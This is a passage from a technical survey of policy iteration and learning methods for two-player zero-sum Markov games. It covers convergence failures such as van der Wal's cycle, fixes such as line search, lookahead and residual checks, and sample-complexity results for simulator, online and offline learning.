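The operator T_π′ is monotone, so applying it repeatedly to V_π produces a nondecreasing sequence that converges to V_π′. An MDP has finitely many pure policies, and policy iteration never returns to a policy after replacing it with a better one, so it stops at an optimal policy.

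*A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) explains where this argument fails when two players improve at once. Let V be the value of a pair of policies, and let both players switch to their minimax policies for V. The agent's switch pushes the value up and the opponent's pushes it down, so TV may be larger or smaller than V. The first inequality can therefore fail, and without it the argument no longer guarantees a rising sequence.

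### Hoffman and Karp: worst-case evaluation

Hoffman and Karp's 1966 method restores the inequality by evaluating the agent's policy against a best response. V_π is then the return that π guarantees, which is the fixed point of the operator T_π that fixes the agent's policy and lets the opponent minimise. T has the same minimum but maximises over the agent's policies instead of fixing one, so TV_π ≥ T_πV_π = V_π. The rest of the MDP proof then applies and shows that V_π′ ≥ TV_π, so each iteration gains at least as much as a step of value iteration. But a player has infinitely many mixed policies, so the method may approach V* without reaching it.

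Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, notes that Hoffman and Karp developed their procedure for games with average rewards, and that it also works with discounting. His version swaps the players' roles from the version above, fixing the opponent's policy and solving the agent's MDP.

The method's weakness is that each evaluation requires solving an MDP, because the opponent still has choices to make. If both policies were fixed, evaluation would only require solving one linear system. In the exit game, this extra work gives no improvement over value iteration. Starting from V = 0, the agent stays with probability 0.5. The opponent's best response is to leave at once, so the policy guarantees 0.5, the same value that value iteration computes. The next two iterations give 0.645 and 0.705, which also match value iteration.

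Van der Wal found a family of methods between the two, which use the same m-round evaluation as the scheme in Perolat and colleagues' error bounds. *Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (van der Wal, 1981) calls such methods "value-oriented" because an extrapolation follows each optimisation step.

Vrieze reports that every member of the family converges and that they all share a stopping test. If m and M are the smallest and largest values of TV − V over all states, where V is the current estimate, then V* lies between TV + γm/(1 − γ) and TV + γM/(1 − γ). A learner can therefore stop when the changes are nearly equal across states, even if they are still large. With the residual bound, it would have to continue until they were small.

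In turn-based games, pure policies suffice, so policy iteration with worst-case evaluation reaches the exact solution after finitely many iterations. *Smoothed Analysis of Policy Iteration and Value Iteration* (Loff and Skomra, 2026) summarises what is known about its running time. With discounting, policy iteration takes time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/(1 − γ). Researchers have built games with γ extremely close to 1, or with average rewards, that force standard versions to take exponentially many steps, although the method works well in practice.

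Loff and Skomra explain part of this gap for games in which the next state depends deterministically on the move. If random noise of size ρ perturbs every payoff, one version of policy iteration solves the game in time polynomial in the number of states and 1/ρ with high probability. The hard examples therefore depend on very precise relationships between payoffs. The result does not cover simultaneous moves.

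### Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak: joint evaluation

In 1969, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a method that needs less computation. It computes both players' minimax policies π and σ from the current estimate V, keeps both fixed, and uses the value of this pair as the next estimate. Finding that value requires solving only one linear system, V′ = R_π,σ + γP_π,σV′.

This is Newton's method for solving TV − V = 0. Newton's method replaces a curve by its tangent at the current point and moves to where the tangent crosses zero. Here the tangent comes from assuming that both players keep their current policies when the values change. The step it produces is

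V′ = V + (I − γP_π,σ)⁻¹(TV − V)

where I is the identity matrix.

In the exit game, the method is very fast:

| Iteration | Worst-case evaluation | Joint evaluation | Error of joint evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.645 | 0.115 |
| 2 | 0.645 | 0.752 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.705 | 0.7597 | 0.00004 |

Each error is roughly the square of the one before, which is typical of Newton's method close to a solution.

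Newton's method can overshoot when it is far from a solution. This does no harm in an MDP, where TV is a maximum of linear functions of V and is therefore convex, so every tangent lies below it. After the first step, Newton's method approaches the solution from one side, so the values improve steadily. The exit game's operator, 1/(2 − 0.9V), is also convex, but in general the value of a matrix game is neither convex nor concave in its payoffs, because one player maximises and the other minimises.

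A short calculation shows when overshooting cannot prevent convergence. Let e be the largest error of V and e′ the largest error of V′. TV lies within γe of V*. Evaluating the fixed pair is a contraction that maps V to TV and leaves V′ unchanged, so V′ lies within γ(e′ + e) of TV. Adding the two distances gives e′ ≤ 2γe + γe′, and therefore

e′ ≤ 2γe/(1 − γ)

The factor 2γ/(1 − γ) is below 1 only if γ < 1/3, the range in which Vrieze says the method always converges. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 18.

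Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak also proved convergence for larger γ if the players have little influence on the next state. In every state, the difference between the largest and smallest probability that any pair of actions gives a next state, summed over all possible next states, must be below (1 − γ)/γ. The method converges in the exit game even though the sum there is 2 and the limit is 0.11. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak suspected that the condition was stricter than necessary, and in 1973 Rao, Chandrasekaran and Nair published a proof that the method always converges.

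### Van der Wal's cycle

The proof was wrong. In 1978, van der Wal published a game on which joint evaluation never settles. The game has one state in which the players act, each with two actions, and γ is 0.75:

| Agent | Opponent: first action | Opponent: second action |
|---|---|---|
| First action | agent gets 3, play continues | agent gets 6, play continues with probability 1/3 |
| Second action | agent gets 2, play continues | agent gets 1, play continues |

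If V is the value of continuing in this state, the payoffs are 3 + 0.75V and 6 + 0.25V in the first row, and 2 + 0.75V and 1 + 0.75V in the second. The true value is 8. The agent then plays its first action and the opponent its second, and the pair is worth 6/(1 − 0.25) = 8. Starting from 0, joint evaluation proceeds as follows:

| Estimate V | Payoffs, first row | Payoffs, second row | Minimax actions | Value of the pair |
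|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 6 | 2, 1 | first, first | 12 |
| 12 | 12, 9 | 11, 10 | second, second | 4 |
| 4 | 6, 7 | 5, 4 | first, first | 12 |

From then on, the estimate alternates between 12 and 4 forever. When V is 4, the opponent sees no reason to end the game early, and the resulting pair has a value of 12, which is too high. When V is 12, ending the game early looks attractive to the opponent, so the agent switches to its second action to avoid that, and the new pair has a value of 4, which is too low. The agent's first action guarantees 8 and its second only 4, so half of the iterations yield a policy with an exploitability of 4.

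The change TV − V is 3 − 0.25V for V up to 6, then 6 − 0.75V up to 10, and 1 − 0.25V above that. A tangent to either of the shallower outer pieces crosses zero on the far side of the solution, but any starting estimate between 6 and 10 reaches the solution in one iteration. Worst-case evaluation from V = 0 also solves this game immediately, finding that the agent's first action guarantees 8.

The failure comes from letting both players revise their policies at once. Randomising plays no part, because every minimax policy in this cycle is pure.

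### Least-squares policy iteration for games

Large games need a version of policy iteration that works with a formula and a set of observed transitions. Lagoudakis and Parr adapted least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), which they had introduced for MDPs a year earlier. The estimate is the linear formula Q̂(s, a, o) = φ(s, a, o)ᵀw. The data are samples (s, a, o, r, s′), each containing a state, both actions, the reward and the next state. An iteration works as follows:

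1. For each sample, solve the matrix game at s′ with payoffs φ(s′, a′, o′)ᵀw. This gives the agent's minimax policy π(s′) and an opponent action o′ that minimises the agent's payoff.
2. Add up over all samples
   A = Σ φ(s, a, o)[φ(s, a, o) − γ Σ_a′ π(s′, a′)φ(s′, a′, o′)]ᵀ and b = Σ φ(s, a, o)r.
3. Solve Aw = b for the new weights, and repeat until they stop changing.

The equations are the LSTD equations, applied to Q-values. They make the gap between Q̂(s, a, o) and r + γ Σ_a′ π(s′, a′)Q̂(s′, a′, o′) uncorrelated with every feature. With 900 weights, the learner solves 900 equations, however many states the game has. It never stores a policy, because it can compute π(s) from the weights when needed.

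Every iteration uses the same samples. The reward and next state depend only on s, a and o, so a new policy changes only which features the learner uses at s′. Reusing samples reduces the need for new play, but in each iteration the learner must still solve a linear program for every distinct next state in the data.

Lagoudakis and Parr state that general bounds for approximate policy iteration apply to LSPI in games. The bounds apply to the exact algorithm they describe earlier in the paper, which uses worst-case evaluation, but not to the equations above. In worst-case evaluation, the opponent's action must minimise the agent's payoff under the new weights. Step 1 instead chooses o′ with the old weights and step 3 keeps it fixed, so LSPI evaluates a fixed pair of policies.

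Van der Wal's game shows the difference. If LSPI has one feature per pair of actions and enough data to make its equations exact, it makes no approximation error. When both players start with their first actions, it computes values of 12, then 4, then 12 again. An error-free bound for worst-case evaluation would give a loss of 0, but every second policy loses 4. The bound can still be applied to LSPI if the gap between the two kinds of evaluation is counted as an error. For the agent's first action, that gap is 12 − 8 = 4, so the bound on the loss becomes 2 × 0.75 × 4/0.25² = 96, although no return in the game exceeds 12. The residual bound remains valid because it applies to any Q-function, however the learner found it.

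LSPI also differs from Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method when the minimax policy is mixed. The opponent then has several minimising actions, and LSPI uses one of them, whereas Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak use the opponent's mixture. In the exit game, staying and leaving are tied at every iteration. If LSPI always picks leaving as o′, the agent's probability of staying goes through 0.500, 0.645 and 0.705, as in value iteration. If it always picks staying, the probability goes through 0.500, 0.846, 0.705, 0.785 and 0.746, approaching 0.760 from alternating sides. Both versions converge, but neither converges as fast as Newton's method.

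A learner could recover worst-case evaluation by keeping π fixed, recomputing o′ from the new weights, and solving the equations again until o′ stopped changing. With a full table, this is policy iteration on the opponent's MDP. It requires the computation that joint evaluation was meant to avoid.

Winnicki and Srikant object that LSPI for games need not converge even without approximation, as van der Wal's game shows. They also object that Perolat and colleagues' scheme with worst-case evaluation has to solve the opponent's problem approximately in every iteration, and that its error bound takes the evaluation error as given without analysing how least squares produces it. This gap matters because a least-squares fit can enlarge the largest error, so the evaluation error in the bound may grow from one iteration to the next.

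### Shorter steps

In 1991, Filar and Tolwinski proposed shortening the step to keep Newton's method from overshooting. Their method computes the same direction d = V′ − V as joint evaluation, then tries steps of length 1, β, β² and so on, for a fraction β. It accepts the first step that satisfies a standard criterion called Armijo's rule. Here, the rule requires a step of length t to reduce the sum of squared changes, ψ² = Σ_s [(TV)(s) − V(s)]², to at most (1 − 2δt) times its old value, for some small constant δ.

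This works on van der Wal's game. The method accepts the first full step, from 0 to 12, because it reduces ψ² from 9 to 4. It rejects the next full step, from 12 to 4, because ψ² would stay at 4. It then tries half the step, which lands on 8, the exact solution.

Filar and Tolwinski claimed to have proved that their method always converges. They argued that ψ² falls in every iteration, so the method cannot cycle, and that ψ² is 0 only at V*. They took for granted that an acceptable step exists. This is true where ψ² is smooth, but ψ² has kinks wherever a player switches between actions.

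Badger and colleagues built a game with three states and γ = 0.6 on which the search for a step never ends. Once play reaches state 2, the reward is −1/2 in every round, and once it reaches state 3, the reward is 1/2 in every round, so these states are worth −1.25 and 1.25. In state 1, the reward is −√2/2, about −0.707, and only the opponent has a choice, between moving to state 2 and moving to state 3. The opponent should choose state 2, which makes state 1 worth −0.707 − 0.6 × 1.25 = −1.457.

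The method starts with all estimates at 0, so states 2 and 3 look equally good, and either choice is a minimax action. Suppose the tie falls to state 3. Joint evaluation then gives the direction d = (0.043, −1.25, 1.25). After any step in this direction, however small, state 2 has a lower estimate than state 3, and the opponent's best choice flips. The estimate for state 1 has risen slightly, but it should have fallen. For a step of length t,

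ψ² = 1 + 0.121t + 1.129t²

which exceeds its starting value of 1 for every positive t. The method therefore tries ever shorter steps and never accepts one.

Only the opponent has a choice in this game, so it is an MDP. The line search, which is meant to prevent overshooting, rejects a full step that would have solved it. With estimates of −1.25 and 1.25 for states 2 and 3, the opponent would pick state 2 in the next iteration, and joint evaluation would return the exact values.

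Filar and Tolwinski's theorem assumes a different starting point, with every estimate equal to the largest reward in absolute value. Badger and colleagues therefore give a second version, with γ = 0.8 and a reward of −1/2 in state 1. From the theorem's starting point, ψ² changes by 3.04t + 12.08t², so again no step is acceptable.

Both examples depend on an exact tie being broken the wrong way. If the tie is broken in favor of state 2, the method solves the first game in one step for any δ up to 1/2. Badger and colleagues think that a modified example might avoid the tie and still fail, with ever shorter steps that approach a kink without crossing it, but they do not construct one. Exact ties can still be common. A learner that starts with equal estimates everywhere has a tie in any state where several actions bring the same immediate reward. In the soccer game, that is almost every state,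 because only goals bring a reward.

Pérolat, Piot and colleagues (2016), in *Softened Approximate Policy Iteration for Markov Games*, extended the idea of shorter steps to function approximation. They show that two existing algorithms are Newton's method applied to different measures of error. Bellman residual minimisation policy iteration comes from minimising the change TV − V itself, and LSPI from minimising only the part of that change that the features can represent. They then replace the Newton steps with quasi-Newton steps, which need only small changes to the code and oscillated less in their experiments.

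On the ICML review page for *Softened Approximate Policy Iteration for Markov Games*, a reviewer observed that the correspondence with LSPI is exact in MDPs but only approximate in games. The reviewer added that the smoothness assumption fails for the new methods too, so they inherit the gap in Filar and Tolwinski's proof and have no convergence guarantee. Pérolat and colleagues acknowledged this and had already pointed out the gap, which Badger and colleagues later demonstrated with a counterexample.

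Estimating the squared Bellman error, where the Bellman error is the change a Bellman update makes to the value estimates, from a single observed next state gives a biased result. On average, the estimate also includes the variance caused by the randomness of that state. The learner may then prefer values that are wrong but vary little. The projected Bellman error avoids this bias, but a small projected error does not imply accurate values if the features are poor.

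### Looking further ahead

Bertsekas (2021), in *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control*, fixes joint evaluation differently. He has the players take turns choosing and makes the evaluation step a contraction with the same factor for all policies. The method suits several processors that update different states at their own pace. Winnicki and Srikant say that it converges but has to store considerably longer vectors, and that nobody had extended it to function approximation when they wrote.

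Winnicki and Srikant's own fix still evaluates both players' policies together, but it improves the value estimate V before the players choose those policies. Their algorithm applies the minimax operator H − 1 times to V, computes both players' minimax policies for the result, and then evaluates that pair for m rounds. Choosing policies after these extra steps is called lookahead, and chess and Go programs do something similar when they search ahead. With H = 1 and unlimited m, the algorithm is the same as Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's.

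Lookahead helps because joint evaluation can multiply the error by at most 2γ/(1 − γ), while each extra application of T shrinks it by γ. With enough applications, the shrinking wins. Winnicki and Srikant prove that the estimates converge to V* at an exponential rate in every discounted game if

γᴴ⁻¹ + 2(1 + γᵐ)γᴴ⁻¹/(1 − γ) < 1

With unlimited m, this requires H = 30 for γ = 0.9 and H = 529 for γ = 0.99. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. With m = 1, the algorithm is value iteration, which converges for every H, yet the condition requires H = 36 when γ = 0.9. In van der Wal's game, the condition requires H = 9, but H = 3 is enough. Starting from the estimate 12, two applications of T give 10 and then 8.5, and the minimax policies for 8.5 are the correct ones.

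The theorem does not show that the algorithm is faster than value iteration. With γ = 0.9, H = 30 and unlimited m, it guarantees that one iteration multiplies the error by at most 0.942. That iteration solves 30 linear programs per state, and 30 steps of value iteration, which solve the same number, would multiply the error by at most 0.042. The proof assumes the worst case for evaluation, in which it increases the error and lookahead has to compensate, so any speedup has to come from evaluation doing better than that.

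More importantly, the method extends to linear function approximation. The learner does lookahead and evaluation only for a chosen set of states and fits the weights to the results by least squares. In the limit, the error of the estimate is at most δ/(1 − κ), where δ is the largest error in fitting the values of the policy pairs that come up. The term κ is the left-hand side of a similar condition that also includes the factor by which the fit can enlarge errors. For γ = 0.9 and unlimited m, 1/(1 − κ) is about 17 with H = 30 and 1.13 with H = 50. Winnicki and Srikant prove a bound of the same form for a learner that observes noisy returns and averages them with shrinking learning rates.

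The Left and Right example shows the effect on a small scale. Value iteration with one feature multiplies the weight by 1.08 in every iteration, because one application of T multiplies the largest value by 0.9 and the fit then multiplies it by 1.2. Any combination of lookahead and evaluation that applies the operators twice before each fit changes the factor to 1.2 × 0.81 = 0.972, so the weight shrinks to 0, its correct value.

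Exact lookahead is normally infeasible in a large game because it requires solving matrix games in every state that play could reach within H rounds. Winnicki and Srikant avoid this for linear Markov games, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features φ(s, a, o). The Q-function built from any estimate V is then linear in the same features, so the formula can always represent the result of applying T. The learner can compute T at a small set of state-action combinations whose features span the feature space, then recover the new weights exactly by least squares.

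Each iteration then solves H matrix games for every state reachable in one round from that set, regardless of how many states the game has. With 100 features, 10 reachable next states per combination and H = 30, each iteration solves 30,000 matrix games. The size of each matrix game still grows with the number of actions. The assumption is also much stronger than assuming linear values, and hand-made features such as the attacker's distance from the goal rarely describe a game's transition probabilities exactly.

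### Checking the residual

Badger and colleagues' algorithm, residual conditioned policy iteration (RCPI), accepts the result of joint evaluation only if the result passes a test. Given an estimate V, it computes both minimax policies and the value U of the pair, as Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak do. It then applies T to U to find its residual. If the residual of U is at most γ times the residual of V, U becomes the next estimate. If not, the algorithm has two options:

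- If at most m applications of T can bring the residual of U down to that level, it applies T to U until the level is reached. The user chooses m.
- Otherwise it discards U and takes an ordinary step of value iteration, from V to TV.

Each iteration therefore multiplies the residual by at most γ, whichever option applies. Since the residual always shrinks, RCPI cannot cycle. It stops when 2γ/(1 − γ) times the residual is below a chosen ε, which ensures that neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. With m = 0, its worst-case number of iterations matches that of value iteration.

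With m = 0, RCPI accepts the step from 0 to 12 in van der Wal's game because the residual falls from 3 to 2. It rejects the step from 12 to 4 because the residual would stay at 2, and moves to 10 instead. From there, it reaches 8 in at most two more iterations. In the three-state game, where Filar and Tolwinski's method gets stuck, the first joint evaluation fails the test because it raises the residual from 0.707 to 1.5. If m allows a repair, one application of T turns the rejected values into the exact solution.

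The guarantee still holds if the linear programs are solved only approximately, but the tolerance must be much finer than the target accuracy. With γ = 0.9, an accuracy of ε requires a tolerance of about ε/700.

Badger and colleagues timed the methods on random games, giving each player between 1 and 10 actions in each state. The small games had 20 to 100 states and γ up to 0.99, and the large ones had 200 to 1,000 states and γ up to 0.999. The median times in seconds were:

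| Method | Small games | Large games |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 3.4 | 253.0 |
| Winnicki and Srikant | 1.0 | not run |
| Hoffman and Karp | 0.5 | not run |
| Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Filar and Tolwinski | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| RCPI | 0.3 | 2.3 |

RCPI took the same median time with m = 0 and with unlimited m. On the large games, it was 110 times faster than value iteration. Badger and colleagues' figures for Markov games show no gap that large over any other algorithm, although they write that RCPI beats other convergent algorithms by several orders of magnitude. Hoffman and Karp's method took less than twice as long as RCPI on the small games, and Badger and colleagues left it out of the large ones because of time limits.

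The two methods without a guarantee were as fast as RCPI on these games, so they seem to fail rarely on random games. Failures are more likely on structured problems. Badger and colleagues also tested robust MDPs, in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities within set limits. On robust inventory problems, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method cycled, while RCPI solved the large instances in a median of 85 to 88 seconds, compared with more than six and a half hours for value iteration. The test prevents these cycles and adds little computation when joint evaluation already works.

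RCPI is tabular and uses a known model of the game. Its test relies on the residual, which is impractical to compute in large games. A learner could estimate the residual from a sample of states, but the proof would no longer hold. Of these fixes for joint evaluation, only lookahead has both a convergence proof for exact values and an error bound for fitted values.

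## How much data is enough when values are approximated

The error bounds in the earlier sections take the size of the errors as given. A learner that does not know the rewards and transition probabilities has to make its errors small by observing play, and another group of theorems bounds how many observations this takes. The number depends on how the learner gets its data:

- A simulator returns a reward and a next state for any state and pair of actions that the learner chooses.
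- In online play, the learner observes only the states that it reaches by playing.
- A fixed dataset records games that others have played, and the learner cannot add to it.

Most of these theorems use games, or episodes, of H rounds instead of discounting, and policies and values may depend on the round. They measure the quality of a pair of policies by its duality gap, which is the most that the agent could earn against the opponent's policy minus the least that the agent's own policy could earn against any opponent. An equilibrium has a gap of 0, and the agent's exploitability never exceeds the gap. The rates below omit constants and logarithmic factors.

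### Learning from a simulator

With a simulator, the learner can try actions in any state without first reaching it. If there are S states and the two players have A and B actions, a table-based learner needs about H⁴S(A + B)/ε² queries to reduce the gap to ε, and no method can do substantially better. The rate depends on A + B instead of A × B because the learner can estimate how well each player's actions do against the other's current policy, without estimating every entry of the Q-table equally well.

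With a linear formula, the number of queries needed no longer depends on the number of states, S. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, report a 2019 result by Jia and colleagues for discounted turn-based games whose transition probabilities depend linearly on d features, where the method needs about d/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) queries. Linearity lets a learner query a few combinations of states and actions and infer the rest, as in Winnicki and Srikant's lookahead method. According to *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games* (2021), Cui and Yang reached the optimal rate for turn-based games in 2020 by estimating a model of the game and solving it.

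### Linear Markov games

Xie and colleagues themselves study online play, where the learner must also decide which actions to try. They assume a linear Markov game, in which the same d features determine both the rewards and the transition probabilities in every round h:

R_h(s, a, o) = φ(s, a, o)ᵀθ_h

P_h(s, a, o, s′) = φ(s, a, o)ᵀμ_h(s′)

The learner knows φ but not θ_h or μ_h. For any estimate V of the next-state values, the updated Q-function is φ(s, a, o)ᵀ[θ_h + Σ_s′ μ_h(s′)V(s′)], so a linear function of φ can represent the result of every Bellman update, as in the lookahead method for linear games. A table is the special case with one feature for each state and pair of actions, so d = SAB. The assumption is strictly stronger than assuming only that Q-functions are linear, and Xie and colleagues suspect that it is necessary for efficient learning.

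Before each episode, the algorithm OMNI-VI works backwards from the last round to the first. It fits the weights to all past data by least squares, then adds a bonus to the fitted values to get an upper estimate Q̄ and subtracts it to get a lower estimate Q̲. The bonus is β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over past observations and β sets the scale. If the values are stored in a table, the bonus for an entry visited n times is β/√(n + 1). With features, even an untried action pair gets a small bonus if its features resemble those of pairs with plenty of data.

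The bonus makes the agent explore, because an agent that acts on its upper estimates either earns as much as it estimated or collects data where its estimates were too high. In a game, the agent should therefore act on the upper estimate Q̄, while the opponent, who wants the payoff to be low, should act on the lower estimate Q̲. The two players then have different payoff tables for the same state, so the game they play there is no longer zero-sum.

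The obvious shortcut is to let each player follow the minimax policy of its own table, but this can give the learner false confidence. Suppose the exit game is in its last round and pays the agent only 0.25 when the opponent leaves and the agent stays. The learner knows every payoff except the one for both staying, which is really 0:

| Agent | Opponent stays | Opponent leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | between 0 and 0.25 | 0.25 |
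| Leaves | 1 | 0 |

Under the upper estimates, the agent's minimax policy is to always stay. Under the lower estimates, the opponent's minimax policy is to stay with probability 0.2. The gap for this pair of policies is 0.20, because the opponent can also always stay, so the agent's policy guarantees 0. The estimates make the gap appear to be at most 0.05, since the pair is worth 0.25 under the upper estimates and 0.20 under the lower ones.

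If the learner instead solves both tables as one game, the agent stays with probability 0.8 and the opponent with probability 0.25, and each policy is a best response according to its owner's table. The upper and lower values are again 0.25 and 0.20, but this time they are correct, because the agent's policy guarantees it 0.20 and the opponent's policy limits the agent to 0.25.

### Correlated equilibrium in place of Nash

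That solution is a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum matrix game, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute one for large tables. Xie and colleagues instead use a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), a probability distribution over pairs of actions. If a referee drew a pair from this distribution and told each player its action, neither player would gain by ignoring the referee and committing to a fixed action in advance. These conditions are linear in the probabilities, so a linear program finds a CCE quickly.

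A CCE is enough because the proof needs only this no-gain condition. Under the CCE, the agent's average payoff on Q̄ is at least what any fixed action would earn on Q̄ against the opponent's marginal distribution. Since Q̄ is at least as high as the true Q-function, the upper value is at least what the agent's best response could earn. Likewise, the lower value is at most what the agent would earn against the opponent's best response. The duality gap is therefore at most the upper value minus the lower value when the players draw their actions independently, each from its own marginal.

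The value of a zero-sum matrix game never changes by more than the largest change in its payoffs, and Shapley's proof starts from this fact. The value of a CCE, however, can jump by more than 1 after a tiny change in the payoffs. OMNI-VI therefore rounds both tables to a fixed grid before solving them, which restores enough stability for its own proof with a negligible loss of accuracy.

Over T total rounds, the gaps of all episodes sum to at most about √(d³H³T). The average gap therefore shrinks as play goes on, and after about d³H⁵/ε² rounds the learner has a policy pair with a gap of at most ε. It can tell which episode produced the best pair because it knows the upper and lower values. The √T growth is optimal, but the known lower bounds left room to improve the upper bound by factors of √d and √H.

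Later work has removed the extra √d, at least in theory. *The Power of Exploiter* (2021) reduces the number of episodes for linear games from order d³ to H²d²/ε², where ε is now a fraction of the largest possible return. With 900 features, as in the 4×4 soccer game, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 8 billion episodes, compared with 7 trillion. Both numbers have to suffice for the hardest game with that many features, and soccer with hand-made features probably does not satisfy the linearity assumption. For linear mixture games, a related model in which the learner knows d possible transition functions and must find the right mixture of them, *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games* proves a rate of dH√T and a matching lower bound.

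Giving each player its own features also reduces the number of features needed. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) credits this idea to two groups working in 2023, and a sharper dependence on the number of actions to Dai and colleagues in 2024. In the 4×4 soccer game, a table has 12,000 joint features, but a separate table for each player has 2,400. This approach instead assumes that each player's rewards and transitions stay linear in its own features whatever the other player's policy is.

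### Playing one side or both

A learner that controls only one player cannot make the opponent explore. In this setting, OMNI-VI needs only upper estimates of the values and solves an ordinary zero-sum matrix game in each state. Its regret, the total amount by which its return falls short of the minimax value, is at most about √(d³H³T) against any opponent.

Low regret does not imply low exploitability. In the exit game, an agent that always stays has negative regret against an opponent that always leaves, yet its policy guarantees nothing against other opponents. *The Power of Exploiter* points out that no algorithm can avoid this, because an algorithm can't learn an equilibrium by playing only against a weak opponent. The regret bound also does not ensure that the agent exploits a weak opponent. Xie and colleagues leave open whether their method could compete with the best fixed policy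 against the opponent's actual play.

*Towards General Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory beyond linear formulas in both settings. The learner starts with a class of candidate Q-functions, such as all the functions that some network can represent. The class must contain the true Q-function (realizability), and applying the minimax operator to any function in the class must give a function that is also in the class (completeness).

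When the learner controls one player, it keeps every candidate value function that roughly satisfies the Bellman equation on the data so far. To test a candidate, it adds up the squared differences between the candidate's values and its one-step targets, then subtracts the smallest sum that any function in the class achieves with the same targets. The subtraction removes the bias that comes from seeing only one next state per observation. In each episode, the learner picks the remaining candidate with the highest value in the starting state and plays that candidate's minimax policy.

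How long this takes depends on how often a surviving candidate can still be badly wrong, which the eluder dimension measures. In a sequence of points, each a state with a pair of actions, a point is independent of the earlier ones if some function in a class has a value above ε at that point while the squares of its values at the earlier points add up to at most ε². The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is independent of those before it. For the minimax eluder dimension, the functions are the candidates' Bellman errors, the differences between each candidate and its own minimax update.

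A candidate function that survives has small errors on past data, so it can have a large error on new data only at a point independent of the earlier ones. The dimension D limits how many such points there can be. In a table, an error in one entry gives no information about the others, so D is about the number of entries. With d linear features, D is about d, up to a logarithmic factor. If the class contains N functions, the regret over K episodes is at most about H√(KD log N). For linear games, this improves on Xie and colleagues' bound by a factor of √d.

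A learner that controls both players can aim for a small gap, but the gap depends on best responses it has never played. A candidate value function may satisfy the Bellman equation perfectly on the collected games and still be badly wrong in the states a best response would reach. Huang and colleagues address this by alternating between optimism and pessimism. The learner takes the agent's policy from the most optimistic candidate. Then it holds that policy fixed, finds the candidate that makes the policy look worst, and has the opponent play the best reply according to that candidate.

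### Training an exploiter

*The Power of Exploiter* builds its algorithm around the same idea, which it adapts from AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Each episode has four steps:

1. The main player takes its minimax policy from the most optimistic surviving Q-function.
2. The exploiter uses past data to estimate the values of a best response to that policy, and plays the reply that looks most damaging.
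3. The two play, and the learner adds the game to its data.
4. The learner discards the candidates that no longer fit.

The learner stops when the main player's optimistic value is close to the exploiter's pessimistic value. The minimax value is at most the optimistic value, and the main player's policy guarantees at least the pessimistic value, so the policy's exploitability is at most the gap between them. If the exploiter's prediction is wrong, playing the game produces data on exactly the replies the learner knew poorly. In the exit game, such an exploiter would soon test an always-staying agent by staying too, which the opponent that always leaves never does.

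The number of episodes needed is at most about H²D log(N)/ε², where D is now a version of the eluder dimension that also covers the errors in evaluating a fixed policy. This bound does not depend on the number of states. One run produces a policy for one player, and a second run with the roles reversed produces the other player's policy.

OMNI-VI's method of solving a joint game works only for function classes in which taking the highest surviving estimate for each pair of actions gives another valid candidate. Suppose, in rock-paper-scissors, that the candidates are the true payoff table and six others, each of which makes one win or one loss larger by 0.1. Each of the three candidates with a larger win favours a different action of the agent. No single candidate gives a mixed policy all three increases, so an optimistic agent always prefers a pure policy, and so does an optimistic opponent.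 But two pure policies in rock-paper-scissors are never best responses to each other, so the joint game has no solution. The exploiter method avoids this problem because its two players choose in turn.

Later work does not seem to have improved on these rates for general classes. *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) samples randomly from the plausible candidates instead of using explicit optimism. Its measure of difficulty is small whenever the exploiter method's dimension is small, but its rate has an extra factor of H. Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, recover the same √K growth as a special case and do not claim a better rate.

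### Which recorded games are enough

In an MDP, a learner with a fixed dataset can find a nearly optimal policy if the data cover the actions of one optimal policy. The learner subtracts a bonus from its value estimates instead of adding one, which lowers the estimates for actions with little data. The optimal policy's actions have plenty of data, so their estimates stay accurate.

The natural extension to games would be data that cover one equilibrium pair. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove that this is not enough. Their example consists of two one-round games that differ in a single payoff:

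| Agent | Opponent: first action | Opponent: second action |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Second action | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

In game 1, both players should choose their first actions, and the value is 0.25. In game 2, both should choose their second actions, and the value is 0.75. A dataset with unlimited observations of the three payoffs the games share covers the equilibrium pair of each game, but it does not show which game the players are in. The best compromise is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/2, which leaves a gap of 0.25 in each game.

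The missing entry is what one player would get by deviating alone from the equilibrium. Cui and Du therefore require unilateral concentration, meaning that the data cover the agent's equilibrium policy against every policy of the opponent, and the opponent's equilibrium policy against every policy of the agent. They prove that this condition is sufficient and that no weaker coverage condition is. For a one-round game with a pure equilibrium, the data must cover one row and one column of the payoff table. The concentrability coefficient in the earlier error bounds requires far more coverage, because it considers every sequence of policies for both players. Records of expert play may still not meet the weaker condition, because they contain few bad moves. In the one-state exit game, both players mix both actions at equilibrium, so equilibrium play alone covers every pair of actions.

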